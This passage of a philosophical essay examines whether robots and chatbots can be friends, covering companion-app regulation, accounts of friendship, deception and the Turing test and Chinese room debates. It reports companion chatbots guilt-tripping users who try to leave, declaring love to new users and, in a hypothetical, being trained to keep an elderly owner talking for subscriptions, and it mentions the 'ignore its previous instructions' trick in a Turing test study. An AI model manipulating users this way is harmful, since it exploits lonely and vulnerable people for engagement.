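They also worry about the opposite problem, that a relationship with a machine has no natural end. One Replika user they quote stopped talking to the chatbot for a day after realising that it might cease to exist if he ever deleted his account. He wondered how he could make sure it would manage without him. Tamagotchi, the virtual pets of the 1990s and 2000s, offered a gentler solution, as some of them grew up, found a partner and moved out.

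### Tactics that keep users talking, and the rules against them

A company that earns money from subscriptions or long sessions has a reason to make leaving difficult. Julian De Freitas and his colleagues at Harvard Business School studied how companion apps responded when users said goodbye. According to Knox and colleagues, the apps commonly tried to make users feel guilty, hinted that they would miss something by leaving, or wrote as though users needed the chatbot's permission to go. A complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission also alleges that Replika overwhelms new users with declarations of love.

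It isn't always clear whether anyone designed these replies. Developers may have trained a chatbot to prolong conversations, and the makers of the Chinese chatbot XiaoIce openly aimed for engagement. But a language model's training on novels and forum posts could also have produced such pleas, and the effect on the user is much the same either way.

Lawmakers have started to regulate companion chatbots, partly in response to lawsuits by families who say that chatbots contributed to young people's suicides. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should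 take a break.

The procedure for suicidal users addresses the gravest danger. Reminders that the companion is not human may do less, because most of the users in these studies already knew that, as did the teenager who felt guilty about a school romance. Reminders to take a break might help someone who has lost track of time.

China's rules for humanlike AI services took effect in July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 addressed ending a conversation more directly than the final rules did. It called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and it required emotional companions to offer an easy way out and to stop when a user asked to leave. Such a rule would still let a company sell a chatbot that tells users it loves them.

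## What friendship requires and whether a robot could meet it

People can become attached to machines and treat them much like friends, but Hanson made the stronger claim that robots would truly be friends. Whether they could be depends on what friendship is. Most philosophers who write about robots start with Aristotle's account, even those who later reject it.

### Aristotle's three kinds of friendship

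Aristotle, in *The Nicomachean Ethics*, denies that anyone can be friends with a lifeless thing. It would be ridiculous to wish wine well, he says, because someone who hopes the wine will keep only wants to have it later. Friends wish each other well for the other's own sake, and each knows that the other does. Two people who admire each other without knowing that the feeling is mutual have goodwill towards each other but are not friends.

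Aristotle distinguished three kinds of friendship by what draws people together. Friends of utility find each other helpful, like neighbours who lend each other tools. Friends of pleasure enjoy each other's company, like regular tennis partners. In a virtue friendship, each friend loves the other's good character and wishes them well for their own sake. Aristotle considered only virtue friendship complete, and he thought it rare because it takes two good people and a long time.

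Later writers have turned virtue friendship into lists of conditions. The philosopher John Danaher gave four in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies: friends share values and interests, they are honest about who they are, neither regards the other as inferior, and they spend time together in varied circumstances. Danaher points out that a tennis partner could lie about his job and family without spoiling the tennis, but such lies would badly damage a virtue friendship. *Are friends electric?*, a review article on relationships with robots, quotes a later definition of his that also includes "mutual good will".

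In *It's Friendship, Jim, but Not as We Know It*, Ryland (2021) collects a longer list of requirements from other philosophers. It adds empathy, special duties towards a friend, and helping each other gain self-knowledge.

### Danaher's argument

Danaher developed his essay into a paper, *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019), which defends the unusual view that robots can be virtue friends. His opponents argue that virtue friendship has the four conditions and that robots cannot meet them all. He accepts the conditions but thinks that robots can meet them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

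1. Virtue friendship requires shared values and goodwill, honesty, equality and varied interaction.
2. Human friends are only roughly equal and share only parts of their lives, so a robot friend need not do better.
3. Robots already meet these looser standards of equality and variety, or soon will.
4. Our only grounds for thinking that human friends are honest and share our values are that they consistently behave as if they do.
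5. If consistent behaviour is enough for a human friend, it is enough for a robot.
6. Robots will be able to behave that consistently.
7. Robots can therefore be virtue friends.

On this view, equality and varied interaction are mostly technical problems. Danaher observes that some of his friends are much more dexterous than he is, most are more sociable, and he meets them only in certain settings. Robots are likewise better than people at some things and worse at others, and a drone could accompany someone almost anywhere.

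Ryland replies that these standards are too easy to meet. A phone stores more than its owner can remember, is worse at art, and goes everywhere with her, but that does not make it a candidate for friendship. We want friends to take part in what we do and enjoy it with us, not merely be present. Danaher himself expected robots to have narrow abilities for some time. That forecast has held up fairly well for activities such as hiking or cooking dinner together, but less well for conversation, because language models have since made talking with machines much more varied.

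Honesty and shared values are harder, because they concern what goes on inside a friend. Danaher says that in human friendships they amount to "certain consistent performances". A friend says and does things that suggest she shares our values, and rarely does anything that suggests a hidden motive. We cannot look into her mind to check. He argues that if we accept her behaviour as sufficient, we should accept the same from a robot.

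But this argument moves from how we recognise a friend to what a friend is. Suppose a swindler spends a year befriending a retired dentist, then dies a week before he planned to empty the dentist's bank account. As far as the dentist could tell, the swindler behaved like a friend to the end, and the dentist reasonably believed he was one, but he wasn't. Danaher could answer that the swindler must have done things that would have given him away, such as finding out where the dentist banked, whereas a robot with no secret plan would leave no such traces. That is a fair answer to the charge that robots resemble swindlers, but a robot with no secret plan could still lack goodwill.

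The paper's abstract can also support a more modest reading, because it describes considering robots our virtue friends as "philosophically reasonable", and a reasonable belief can be false, as the dentist's was. On that reading, the argument needs a robot's behaviour to be about as good evidence of what lies behind it as a person's behaviour is.

### Whether a robot's behaviour is good evidence

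Prvulovich (2025), in *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?*, a prize-winning student essay from Oxford, argues that an AI's convincing performance of friendship is not enough reason to believe it has feelings or intentions. A theatregoer who watches an actor weep does not conclude that he is sad, however convincing he is, because she knows he is acting. According to Prvulovich, we have a similar reason to doubt an AI's performance, because we know that a language model learns statistical patterns in text and predicts what comes next. We have reason to believe other people's performances because each of us knows from our own case that a human being can have feelings and intentions.

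Prvulovich also says that such processes seem to be the "wrong materials" for feeling. This is the weaker part of the argument, since brain cells exchanging chemicals don't look like promising materials either. The comparison with the actor does not depend on this claim. An actor would weep in that scene whether or not he was sad, so his tears are weak evidence of sadness. The same applies to affectionate sentences from a language model trained on human letters, novels and chat, which would probably produce them with or without feeling affection. The sentences would be better evidence if the model had learned to speak without examples of people expressing affection.

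Defenders of robot friendship often reply that people are programmed too. Hot Air's *Let's embrace robot relationships* (2018) says we have every reason to suspect that evolution and culture program us to form loving attachments. Weijers and Munn (2022), in *Human-AI friendship*, similarly argue that whom we like and why depend on genes and upbringing we did not choose. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a programmed attachment cannot be real, but Prvulovich questions whether the attachment exists at all. A mother's love is no less real for having an evolutionary explanation, but an ability to imitate other mothers would not show that she loves her child.

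The philosopher Sven Nyholm objects that we want more from friends than behaviour. Utrecht University's *Can humans be friends with a robot?* reports his view that people care about what others think, and that a robot without emotions cannot provide that kind of intimacy. Someone who tells a friend good news hopes the friend will be pleased, and might be disappointed to learn that the friend had smiled convincingly from long practice but felt nothing. *Humans and Robots*, a review of Nyholm's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, quotes him as writing that a robot's inner life is "robotic in nature" and that we should not confuse it with a human's or an animal's.

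Neither Nyholm nor Alexis Elder, who wrote a book on friendship, robots and social media, rules out robot friends forever. Elder argues that today's social robots provide the experience of friendship without what makes friends valuable. But she accepts that an android like Data in *Star Trek* could value things and so be a friend. In *From Sex Robots to Love Robots*, Nyholm and Frank tentatively conclude that mutual love between a person and a sex robot is possible in principle but hard to achieve. They and Danaher therefore disagree mainly about whether a robot friend must have something like feelings or values, or need only behave as if it did.

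### Friendship as a performance

Danaher took the idea of performance partly from Erving Goffman, a sociologist who compared everyday behaviour to acting. A waiter who dislikes a customer smiles anyway. Friends also perform a little, as when they laugh at a poor joke. Danaher and others argue that if people can remain friends while pretending, a robot that only pretends might be a friend as well.

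Coggins (2025), in *Friends are not “electric” (characters)*, argues that Goffman's sociology supports the opposite conclusion. She describes a gay man who passes as straight at work because he fears discrimination. Over many lunches he comes to trust one colleague, and one day he tells this colleague that he is gay, which he can't do while keeping up the performance. Coggins believes that every friendship begins when someone stops managing an impression and reveals something true about their life, though usually at less risk. In her view, a robot has no experiences and therefore no life story to reveal, so whatever it confides is fiction and it never stops performing.

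This explains well why invented confidences from a chatbot can seem hollow. But requiring a disclosure in every friendship seems too strong. Two brothers who grew up in the same room may become close friends as adults without having anything to reveal to each other. A robot also has a history of sorts, and could truthfully report that it spent two months in a repair shop or that its previous owner returned it. But such a report lacks risk. The man in Coggins's example could lose his colleague's respect or his job, and he trusts the colleague not to let that happen. A robot can't show trust in this way unless something can go badly for it.

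### A friend that cannot leave

A companion robot usually belongs to the person it befriends. It can't refuse her company or move out, so the two don't seem equal. Danaher's defence of rough equality concerns abilities, and Ryland objects that it leaves out moral, legal and social status. In her example, Ann has full rights and social standing, while Catherine lacks some of these because she has dementia or belongs to an ostracised group. Ryland thinks we should call the two women unequal even if their talents balance out, and that robots are unequal to people in a similar way. Nyholm also suggests that equal moral status may be what matters between friends.

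The example works against Danaher, who accepts equality as a condition of friendship. It doesn't show that Ann and Catherine cannot be friends, and Ryland does not claim that it does. Elsewhere in the paper she argues that friendships flourish across differences of class, race and education.

Being unable to leave need not prevent friendship either. Prisoners who share a cell can't get away from each other, and some become friends. But each can still be cold, keep his thoughts to himself or refuse a favour, so his warmth is evidence of how he feels about the other. If a robot must respond warmly to whatever its owner says, its warmth gives her no evidence of its attitude to her. A robot that sometimes declined to talk might be a better candidate for friendship, though it would probably be a worse product.

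The essay on Hot Air discusses a related worry, that a robot may serve someone else's purposes and betray its owner. It responds that human relationships carry similar risks and, citing the philosopher Alexander Nehamas, that the possibility of betrayal is often part of what makes them valuable. This supports the case for friendship with a robot that might one day turn on its owner. But it seems to weaken the case for friendship with a robot that can only stay and be agreeable, since the owner takes no risk in trusting it.

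### A friend with no good of its own

Aristotle's remark about wine raises a doubt about whether a robot's owner could be its friend. A friend must wish the robot well for its own sake, but perhaps nothing is good or bad for a robot, in which case the owner would have nothing good to wish for it.

Weijers and Munn reply that people readily care about lifeless or mindless things. Some value rivers and ecosystems for their own sake. Someone who has lovingly restored a car may hope that the next owner looks after it. Replika users ask their chatbots how they are feeling and try to support them. These examples show that people can have this attitude, but not that it makes sense in every case. The person who restored the car could simply want good work not to go to waste.

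A machine that exists only to serve raises a further problem. Weijers and Munn suggest that helping its user may be a chatbot's main or even only ultimate goal. If so, whatever counts as success for the chatbot benefits the user. A user who wishes it success is therefore wishing herself well, much as a drinker who hopes the wine will keep wants it for himself.

Danaher's better reply, in the IEET essay, is that future robots might become conscious and develop inner lives. A robot that could enjoy or suffer things would have a good of its own. His argument from behaviour is less useful here, because a robot could be made to ask for rest every evening whether or not rest did it any good.

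### Danaher's fallback

Danaher defends relationships with robots even if they fall short of being virtue friends, because he says they can still be friends of utility or pleasure. One of his examples is Boomer, a bomb-disposal robot that blew up in Iraq. According to the IEET essay, soldiers gave it a funeral with a 21-gun salute and awarded it a Purple Heart and a Bronze Star. He thinks they had formed a valuable bond with it, even though the goodwill came only from them.

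Aristotle requires recognised goodwill on both sides of any friendship, even between people who find each other merely useful or pleasant, so he would not have called this a friendship. Danaher defines these lesser friendships by what at least one party gets out of them. Robots easily meet that definition, but so does a bicycle that its owner finds useful or enjoys riding. Few critics deny that robots can be useful and enjoyable, so calling this friendship adds little.

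Critics worry more that lesser friendships will crowd out better ones. Danaher considers two ways this could happen: old people might have only robots for company, or people used to undemanding robots might become shallower with each other. He calls it fanciful that anyone would force people to deal only with robots, and thinks relatives are more likely to stay away because care is tiring and unpleasant. A robot could even help, because if it lifts a father out of bed and reminds him to take his pills, his daughter can visit him more as an equal and less as a nurse.

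This seems right if the daughter still visits. It is less reassuring if she stops because the robot is there, which could happen without anyone forcing her. Trials and surveys of companion chatbots have so far given mixed results on whether users spend less time with other people, so they don't give either side much support.

### Ryland's degrees of friendship

Ryland agrees with the critics that present robots cannot meet all the traditional conditions for friendship, but she thinks the conditions are too strict for people as well. The only one she considers necessary is mutual good will, since a person cannot be friends with someone who intends to harm them. The other conditions are optional but make a friendship stronger.

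She illustrates this with three human friends. Bill is a colleague with whom she shares good will and activities such as after-work drinks. May is a pen pal with whom she shares good will, empathy and a sense of equality. Sam is an old friend with whom she shares good will, activities, empathy, special duties and an acknowledged friendship. All three are real friends, though Bill is the least close and Sam the closest. A present-day robot could be something like Bill. Future robots that could give and receive empathy would be closer friends.

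The argument now depends on whether the robot has good will. Ryland regards doubts about this as largely baseless and blames them on films and novels about murderous robots. She points out that programming stops social robots from harming people. But a robot can be harmless without having good will, just as a kettle with a safety switch won't scald its owner but doesn't wish her well. Ryland's own objection to Danaher would also apply here, because a phone is harmless and takes part in many of its owner's activities. She avoids this problem by limiting her account to social robots, which resemble people or animals and can hold a conversation, but she does not show that these features give a robot good will.

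Nyholm worries that such accounts leave a "fairly watered-down and less interesting sense of friendship". Ryland answers that even a slight friendship is genuine and worth having. This is convincing in Bill's case. He may be only pleasant company on a Friday, but he might well mind if someone insulted her in a meeting.

### The Waikato account: friendship without feeling

Weijers and Munn, of the University of Waikato in New Zealand, go further than Ryland and say that friendships with AI already exist. They think philosophers are wrong to require friends to feel love, or joy at each other's successes. In their view, we value such feelings because they usually lead to caring intentions and behaviour.

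They support this with several examples. Shelly and Sam both want their friend Charlie to do well, but Shelly is emotional and Sam is not. When Charlie loses a relative, Shelly may be too distraught to help, while Sam comes and helps. People with depersonalisation disorder can feel so detached from the world that they stop feeling love. One who recovered said he had still known he loved his family, but only "academically". It would be cruel, and probably false, to tell such a person that he had no friends.

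The account they propose has two requirements, which are together sufficient for friendship:

- Each party has positive intentions towards the other, meaning that each wants good things for the other and considers them worth bringing about.
- Rewarding interactions clearly outweigh neutral and unpleasant ones, for both parties.

A con artist fails the first requirement, even if he feels a little sorry for his victim. Two colleagues who wish everyone well but bore each other fail the second. Weijers and Munn argue that Replika can meet both. It can meet the first because its goals include benefiting its user. For the second, the user's positive ratings can count as rewards for Replika, and many people have talked to it almost daily for years when they could have stopped if they found it unrewarding.

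The example of depersonalisation shows that someone can be a friend without feeling much at the time, but not that something could be a friend if it had never felt anything. The patient knew that his family mattered to him, and he presumably minded being unable to feel it.

Prvulovich makes a different objection, that a nurse or teacher can have caring intentions and enjoy the company of those in her care without being their friend. Part of the appeal of friendship is that someone has singled us out, and a chatbot that would be just as devoted to the next subscriber has not singled us out. Weijers and Munn could accept this and say that such a friendship is less flattering than most.

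Their claim about Replika also depends on the software's actual aim. Developers may say that a chatbot exists to benefit its users, while its training rewards it for keeping them in conversation. These aims can conflict, as when a lonely user would do better to close the app and ring her sister. Some companion apps show pleading messages when users try to leave, which suggests that the second aim sometimes takes priority. If so, the chatbot is not a friend by the Waikato account's standard.

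### Quasi-friendship

Hornsby (2025), in *Can humans be friends with social robots?*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Leeds, gives a stricter account, in which friends must love each other and recognise each other as friends. Relationships with existing robots meet neither condition, but Hornsby tries to explain why they look like friendship and calls some of them quasi-friendships, where "quasi" means apparently but not really.

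Relationships between humans and robots look like friendships for two reasons. First, the human can imagine that the conditions for friendship are met. Second, the human and the robot can do, or imitate, things that friends often do but need not, such as giving presents, spending time together and exchanging kind words. People understandably find this behaviour persuasive, since it is also common in clubs and marriages.

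Hornsby then distinguishes users who believe, in a certain way, that the robot is a friend, and are deluded, from those who only imagine it as a game of make-believe. Hornsby thinks that neither relationship is bad in itself and that some people may benefit a good deal, but that quasi-friendships are worth less than human friendships and would have no place in an ideal human life.

This distinction fits some puzzling findings about companion chatbots. The teenager who felt guilty about a school romance knew that the chatbot was not real. The guilt is compatible with make-believe, since people can cry at a film without believing in it. But if the teenager gave up the romance to spare the chatbot's feelings, make-believe would be affecting real decisions, and it would be harder to call it only imagining.

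Some users may also fit neither description. Suppose a user agrees with Weijers and Munn that friendship requires no feeling, and calls her chatbot a friend for that reason. If Hornsby is right, this user is mistaken about friendship, but she has no false belief about what the chatbot feels. "Deluded" seems the wrong word for her, and Hornsby's claim may not apply to her, since it is restricted to a certain kind of belief.

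### Children

Constantinescu and colleagues (2022), in *Children-Robot Friendship, Moral Agency, and Aristotelian Virtue Development*, agree that robots cannot be virtue friends. They argue that a virtue friend must be a moral agent, someone who deliberates and acts freely and can therefore deserve praise or blame. They think an adult who takes a robot for a true friend shows poor judgement, because kindness to it does nobody any good. Children, however, are still learning to deliberate and cannot yet form virtue friendships with anyone, so being kind to a robot can be practice for them.

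Constantinescu and colleagues compare robots to imaginary friends and teddy bears. In a study they cite, 65% of seven-year-olds had had an imaginary friend, and 28% of twelve-year-olds still had one. Such companions help children imagine how things look to someone else. When a child says she wants a robot to be her friend, Constantinescu and colleagues interpret this as an invitation to play a game. But they set conditions: the robot should be open about what it can and cannot do, it should not return affection as a true friend would, and parents, developers and marketers should be held responsible for any harm.

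One weakness of the comparison is that a child makes up both sides of a conversation with a teddy bear. Robovie spoke its own lines about hurt feelings, and the researchers doubted that the children who attributed feelings to it were only playing along. So some children may believe what a robot says when adults assume they are playing. The condition that robots should not return affection is therefore very important, but much of the market for companion robots depends on breaking it.

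### Who deceives whom

A common moral objection to robot friends is that they deceive people. According to Coggins, Robert and Linda Sparrow argued in 2006 that a robot that acts as if it cares can make an old person falsely believe that it does. Anyone who plays along with that belief takes part in a lie. Elder calls one chapter of her book "False Friends and False Coinage", and the comparison with forged money is apt. Someone can buy groceries with forged notes for years and may never find out, but she doesn't have the money she thinks she has.

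It is less obvious who is doing the deceiving when the user knows that she is talking to a machine. If deception requires an intention to mislead, the robot may be unable to deceive anyone. Amanda and Noel Sharkey avoid this problem by defining deception by its result. On their definition, it occurs whenever a robot's appearance and programmed behaviour create an illusion, such as that the robot understands or loves someone. Even then, a user who doesn't have the illusion isn't deceived, just as a theatregoer isn't deceived by an actor pretending to weep.

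But a user can know that her companion is a machine and still be wrong about it. She may think that it enjoys her visits, keeps her secrets, or asks her to stay for her own good. Telling her that it is an AI corrects none of these beliefs. Coggins points out that robots almost always send what they hear to their manufacturers, whereas a friend should keep a secret. The company is the likely deceiver here, because it knows where the recordings go and why the robot asks her to stay, and it profits if she doesn't know.

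People other than the manufacturer can also be responsible for deception. A son who assures his confused mother that the robot loves her has deceived her, even if the manufacturer described the robot accurately. Some users also deceive themselves, perhaps more often when they feel low.

Danaher argues that robot friendship need not involve deception. If a robot seems to care and everything it does confirms this, he sees nothing misleading about it. That argument works only if caring consists in the behaviour, which his critics dispute. Ryland argues more cautiously that someone can call a robot a friend without claiming that it loves or empathises, so the word need not mislead. It may still mislead in practice, because most people who hear "friend" expect more than good will and shared activities.

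### One owner and one robot

People who hold different accounts of friendship can disagree about a case even when they agree on all the facts. Suppose Ruth, who is 74 and lives alone, has had a robot for three years. It remembers her late husband's name and the date of her hip operation. It comforts her when she can't sleep, and it can't leave or refuse her company. She knows it is a machine and calls it her friend. As far as anyone can tell, it aims only at her well-being and has no feelings.

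The next table also changes one fact at a time. In one variation, the manufacturer has secretly trained the robot to keep Ruth talking so that she renews her subscription. In the other, scientists establish that the robot feels affection for her and knows that she returns it. None of these philosophers discusses Ruth, so the verdicts are inferences from their accounts.

| What friendship requires | Robot as described | Trained to sell subscriptions | Feels affection |
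|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised mutual goodwill (Aristotle's definition) | Not a friend | Not a friend | Probably a friend |
| Consistent friendly behaviour | Possibly a virtue friend | A friend until the sales motive shows | Possibly a virtue friend |
| Good will, with degrees | A slight friend | Not a friend | A closer friend |
| Positive intentions and rewarding interactions | A friend | Probably not a friend | A friend |
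| Truthful disclosure of a life story | Not a friend | Not a friend | Possibly a friend |
| Mutual love and recognition | A quasi-friend | A quasi-friend | Probably a friend |
| Moral agency, for virtue friendship | Not a virtue friend | Not a virtue friend | Not unless it can also deliberate |

Ryland and Weijers and Munn think that whether the robot is Ruth's friend depends largely on the manufacturer. In their view, an investigator could settle the question by examining how the company trained the robot and whether the robot ever encourages Ruth to see other people when that would cost the company money. Hornsby thinks such an investigation would show whether somebody was exploiting Ruth, but that the robot was never her friend. Only the discovery that the robot felt affection could change Hornsby's conclusion. That discovery would matter little to Weijers and Munn, who don't think friendship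 depends on feelings.

Danaher's account gives the oddest result in the subscription case. As long as the robot's sales motive stays well hidden, Ruth has the same grounds for calling it a friend as before. Danaher would probably say that she is in the same position as anyone with a false human friend. That is true, but such people are wrong about having a friend, and they usually say so when they find out.

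Ruth's eight-year-old grandson also talks to the robot on Sundays. Constantinescu and colleagues could welcome his kindness to it as practice, but still think that Ruth ought to know better if she takes it for a true friend. That seems harsh if Ruth is only playing too, which Hornsby would allow.

Her attitude towards the robot matters too. Suppose the manufacturer offers to replace it with a newer model that has all its memories, and will scrap the old one. If she agrees at once because the new one has a nicer voice, she probably did not wish the old robot well for its own sake, unless she thinks it survives in the new body. If she refuses, she may be showing a friend's loyalty, even though the robot will never know about it.

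## Whether fluent speech shows understanding

When a robot says it understands how its owner feels, the owner has little evidence of this beyond its conversation. Philosophers have disagreed for almost four centuries about how much conversation can show about understanding.

### Conversation as a test of mind

The French philosopher René Descartes thought conversation could expose any machine that looked like a person. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), he accepted that such a machine might speak in response to touch. It might ask what someone wanted when touched in one place, and cry out that it was being hurt when touched in another. But he thought no machine could arrange its words in different ways to answer whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest people can.

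Descartes reasoned that a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action, whereas people can apply reason to any situation. He concluded that, in practice, no machine could have enough parts to deal with everything that happens in life. His argument fits scripted robots rather well. Wieringa's robot cried when people shook it, much like the machine Descartes imagined, and Sophia could miss the point of an unplanned question. But a language model has no stored line for each question, and a good one can answer almost anything. Anyone who accepts Descartes's test must now either conclude that such programs can reason or find something wrong with the test.

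In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) dismissed the question "Can machines think?" as too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. In the first version, a man and a woman exchange typed messages with an interrogator, who tries to tell which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's place. In the usual modern version, called the Turing test, a machine and a person each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

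The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson objected in 1949 that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it. Turing replied that examiners already use conversation to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". He imagined an examiner questioning a machine about a line in its sonnet that compares someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one.

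An oral examination like this tests understanding much better than small talk, because the examiner keeps changing the case and the machine has to follow. It doesn't meet Jefferson's demand for feeling. Turing answered that we can't check other people's feelings either, and that we politely assume everyone thinks.

### The 2025 Turing test

Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly telling a person from a machine after five minutes. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) tested three language models and ELIZA. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a program side by side for up to five minutes, then decided which was human. The 284 participants were psychology students and online workers, and the researchers analysed 1,023 games.

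All the language models received some background information and instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human. In some games they also received a "persona", a description of the character to play.

| Program | Share of games in which the interrogator took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% |
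| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human much more often than they picked the real person. Even without the persona, it fulfilled Turing's prediction, since interrogators were right only 64% of the time.

The persona raised GPT-4.5's score by 37 points without adding to the model's knowledge of English, so those points can't measure understanding. The instructions told the model to play an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, leaves out full stops and apostrophes, doesn't know much about the world and usually answers in fewer than five words. This role suits a program, as the role of therapist suited ELIZA, because nobody expects long or well-informed answers from either character.

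Jones and Bergen reply that superficial tricks can't fully explain the program's success, because in every game it won, it had to seem more human than the person did. But the person was also typing short messages to a stranger and had little chance to show understanding. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The reasons they gave most often for their verdicts concerned style, such as a typing error. They were most accurate when they said something strange to see how the other side would react, or tried a trick such as telling it to ignore its previous instructions.

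ELIZA's score also suggests that the test measures something other than understanding. Some interrogators judged it to be human because they thought an AI would not be so rude. It did about as well as GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o can discuss a sonnet and ELIZA can only repeat parts of the question. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness. Their result means that people who make friends online can no longer reliably tell from five minutes of chat whether they are talking to a person.

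### The Chinese room

The American philosopher John Searle (1980) argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that even perfect answers would not show that a program understood them. His main example was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. A person asked whether he ate it will say no, although the story doesn't mention this. Schank's programs could draw similar conclusions, and some researchers claimed that the programs literally understood the stories.

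Searle's thought experiment runs as follows:

1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing.
2. People outside give him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first batch by their shapes.
3. They give him a third batch, with rules for choosing which symbols to hand back.
4. Unknown to him, they call the three batches a script, a story and questions. They call the rules a program and the symbols he hands back answers.
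5. He eventually becomes so good at following the rules, and the rules become so good, that his answers match those of a native speaker.
6. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese.
7. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so running the program can't be enough to make it understand Chinese.

This conclusion allows for machines that think. Searle considers the brain a machine and accepts that people might one day build an artificial one with the same causal powers. He denies only that running the right program would be enough for thought, whatever the computer is made of.

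According to the systems reply, one of several replies Searle reports, the man is only part of a larger system that includes the rule book and scratch paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle responds that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese.

This answer assumes that a system inside a person can't understand anything that the person doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives two examples that make this doubtful. In 1948 Turing described a chess program that a person could carry out by hand without knowing how to play chess. Someone who memorised it could play well without realising they were playing a game. The philosopher David Cole imagined that each of his brain cells was conscious. None of them would understand English,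 and they might find it absurd that together they produced someone who did.

Searle replies to such examples that the Chinese-processing part of the man doesn't know the story is about hamburgers and only matches one squiggle with another. The two sides disagree about exactly this, so neither the examples nor his reply settles the question. Searle also warns that if turning inputs into outputs were enough for understanding, the stomach might understand something too. A defender of the systems reply can respond that a stomach can't answer questions about hamburgers.

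Searle's picture of a man with a rule book is less helpful for programs as large as modern ones. A language model with 100 billion parameters performs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions for each word. If the man did one every second, he would need more than six thousand years per word. This doesn't refute Searle, because running a program slowly doesn't change the program. But people who feel sure that nothing in the room understands Chinese are probably picturing a man looking things up in a book, and that feeling may be a poor guide to a process this large.

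Others objected that our only evidence that other people understand is their behaviour, so we should judge computers the same way. Searle replied that he was asking what understanding is, not how we detect it. Danaher's critics make a similar distinction when they say that behaving like a friend is only evidence of being one.

The robot reply is especially relevant to machines like Sophia. It proposes putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that the program controls real seeing and moving. Searle first points out that this concedes part of his argument, because it adds causal links between the program and the outside world. He then imagines the man inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols the man receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands back move the robot's arms, but he doesn't know this. The man is still only matching shapes,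 so Searle concludes that the camera and motors have added no understanding.

### Symbol grounding and the octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a machine could mean something to the machine, not only to the people who read them. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) recounts his example of someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese dictionary. Each definition would lead only to more Chinese words. As *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) explains, Harnad concluded that at least some symbols must get their meaning from the world outside the system. This connection of words to things through perception and action is called symbol grounding.

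Harnad also proposed a solution, which *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) summarises. In his account, a creature's senses first produce copies of what reaches them, which let it tell two things apart. The creature then reduces these copies to the features that identify a kind of thing. The reduced copies ground a basic set of words, and combinations of these words can give other words their meaning. In Harnad's example, a person who knows horses and stripes by sight can learn from a sentence that a zebra is a striped horse, and then recognise the first zebra she sees.

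Harnad's problem, unlike Searle's, might therefore have an engineering solution. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) mentions work in which robots learned words through sight and sound, and notes that the AI researcher Luc Steels considered the problem solved to some extent. But *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized in artificial agents* (2015) argues that none of the proposed solutions explains how a machine's internal states can be about anything without a person to interpret them.

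Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, apply a similar argument to language models. They claim that a system trained only on the form of language (the words themselves) cannot learn meaning. They define meaning as a relation between words and something outside language, such as what a speaker wants to communicate.

They illustrate the claim with a story. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns which replies tend to follow which messages, but it has never seen anything on the islands. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of them. Its small talk is convincing, and it can even respond politely when the other islander describes a catapult she has built from coconuts. Then she writes that an angry bear is chasing her, that she has some sticks, and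 that she needs help defending herself. The octopus has nothing useful to say, because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

A current language model would have plenty of advice about fighting off a bear with sticks. Bender and Koller can reply that it was trained on far more text than the octopus saw, and that more text improves the imitation without adding meaning. This reply is consistent, but it makes the story less persuasive. The octopus seems not to understand because it gets stuck when something new happens. If a program doesn't get stuck, the only remaining reason to say it doesn't understand is their definition of meaning.

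Their argument also fits today's assistants less well than it fit the models of 2020. Developers train assistants partly on people's judgements of which answers are better, and they train many of them on pictures too. But the original view is still current, and *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) presents text as ungrounded, like the symbols Harnad described.

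### Language models with cameras and motors

Some robots now have a language model that receives camera images and chooses actions, so they resemble the machine in the robot reply. Searle would still object that the camera turns light into numbers, and the man in the Chinese room could calculate with those numbers without knowing that they came from a camera.

Other philosophers give the connection more weight. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* links the robot reply to causal theories of reference, which hold that a word refers to something because of a causal connection with it. Harnad also thinks the connection matters, but he sets a high standard for it. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), he distinguishes a machine that matches people only in conversation from one that also matches them in what it can perceive and do, with its words grounded in those abilities,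 a standard no robot is close to meeting yet.

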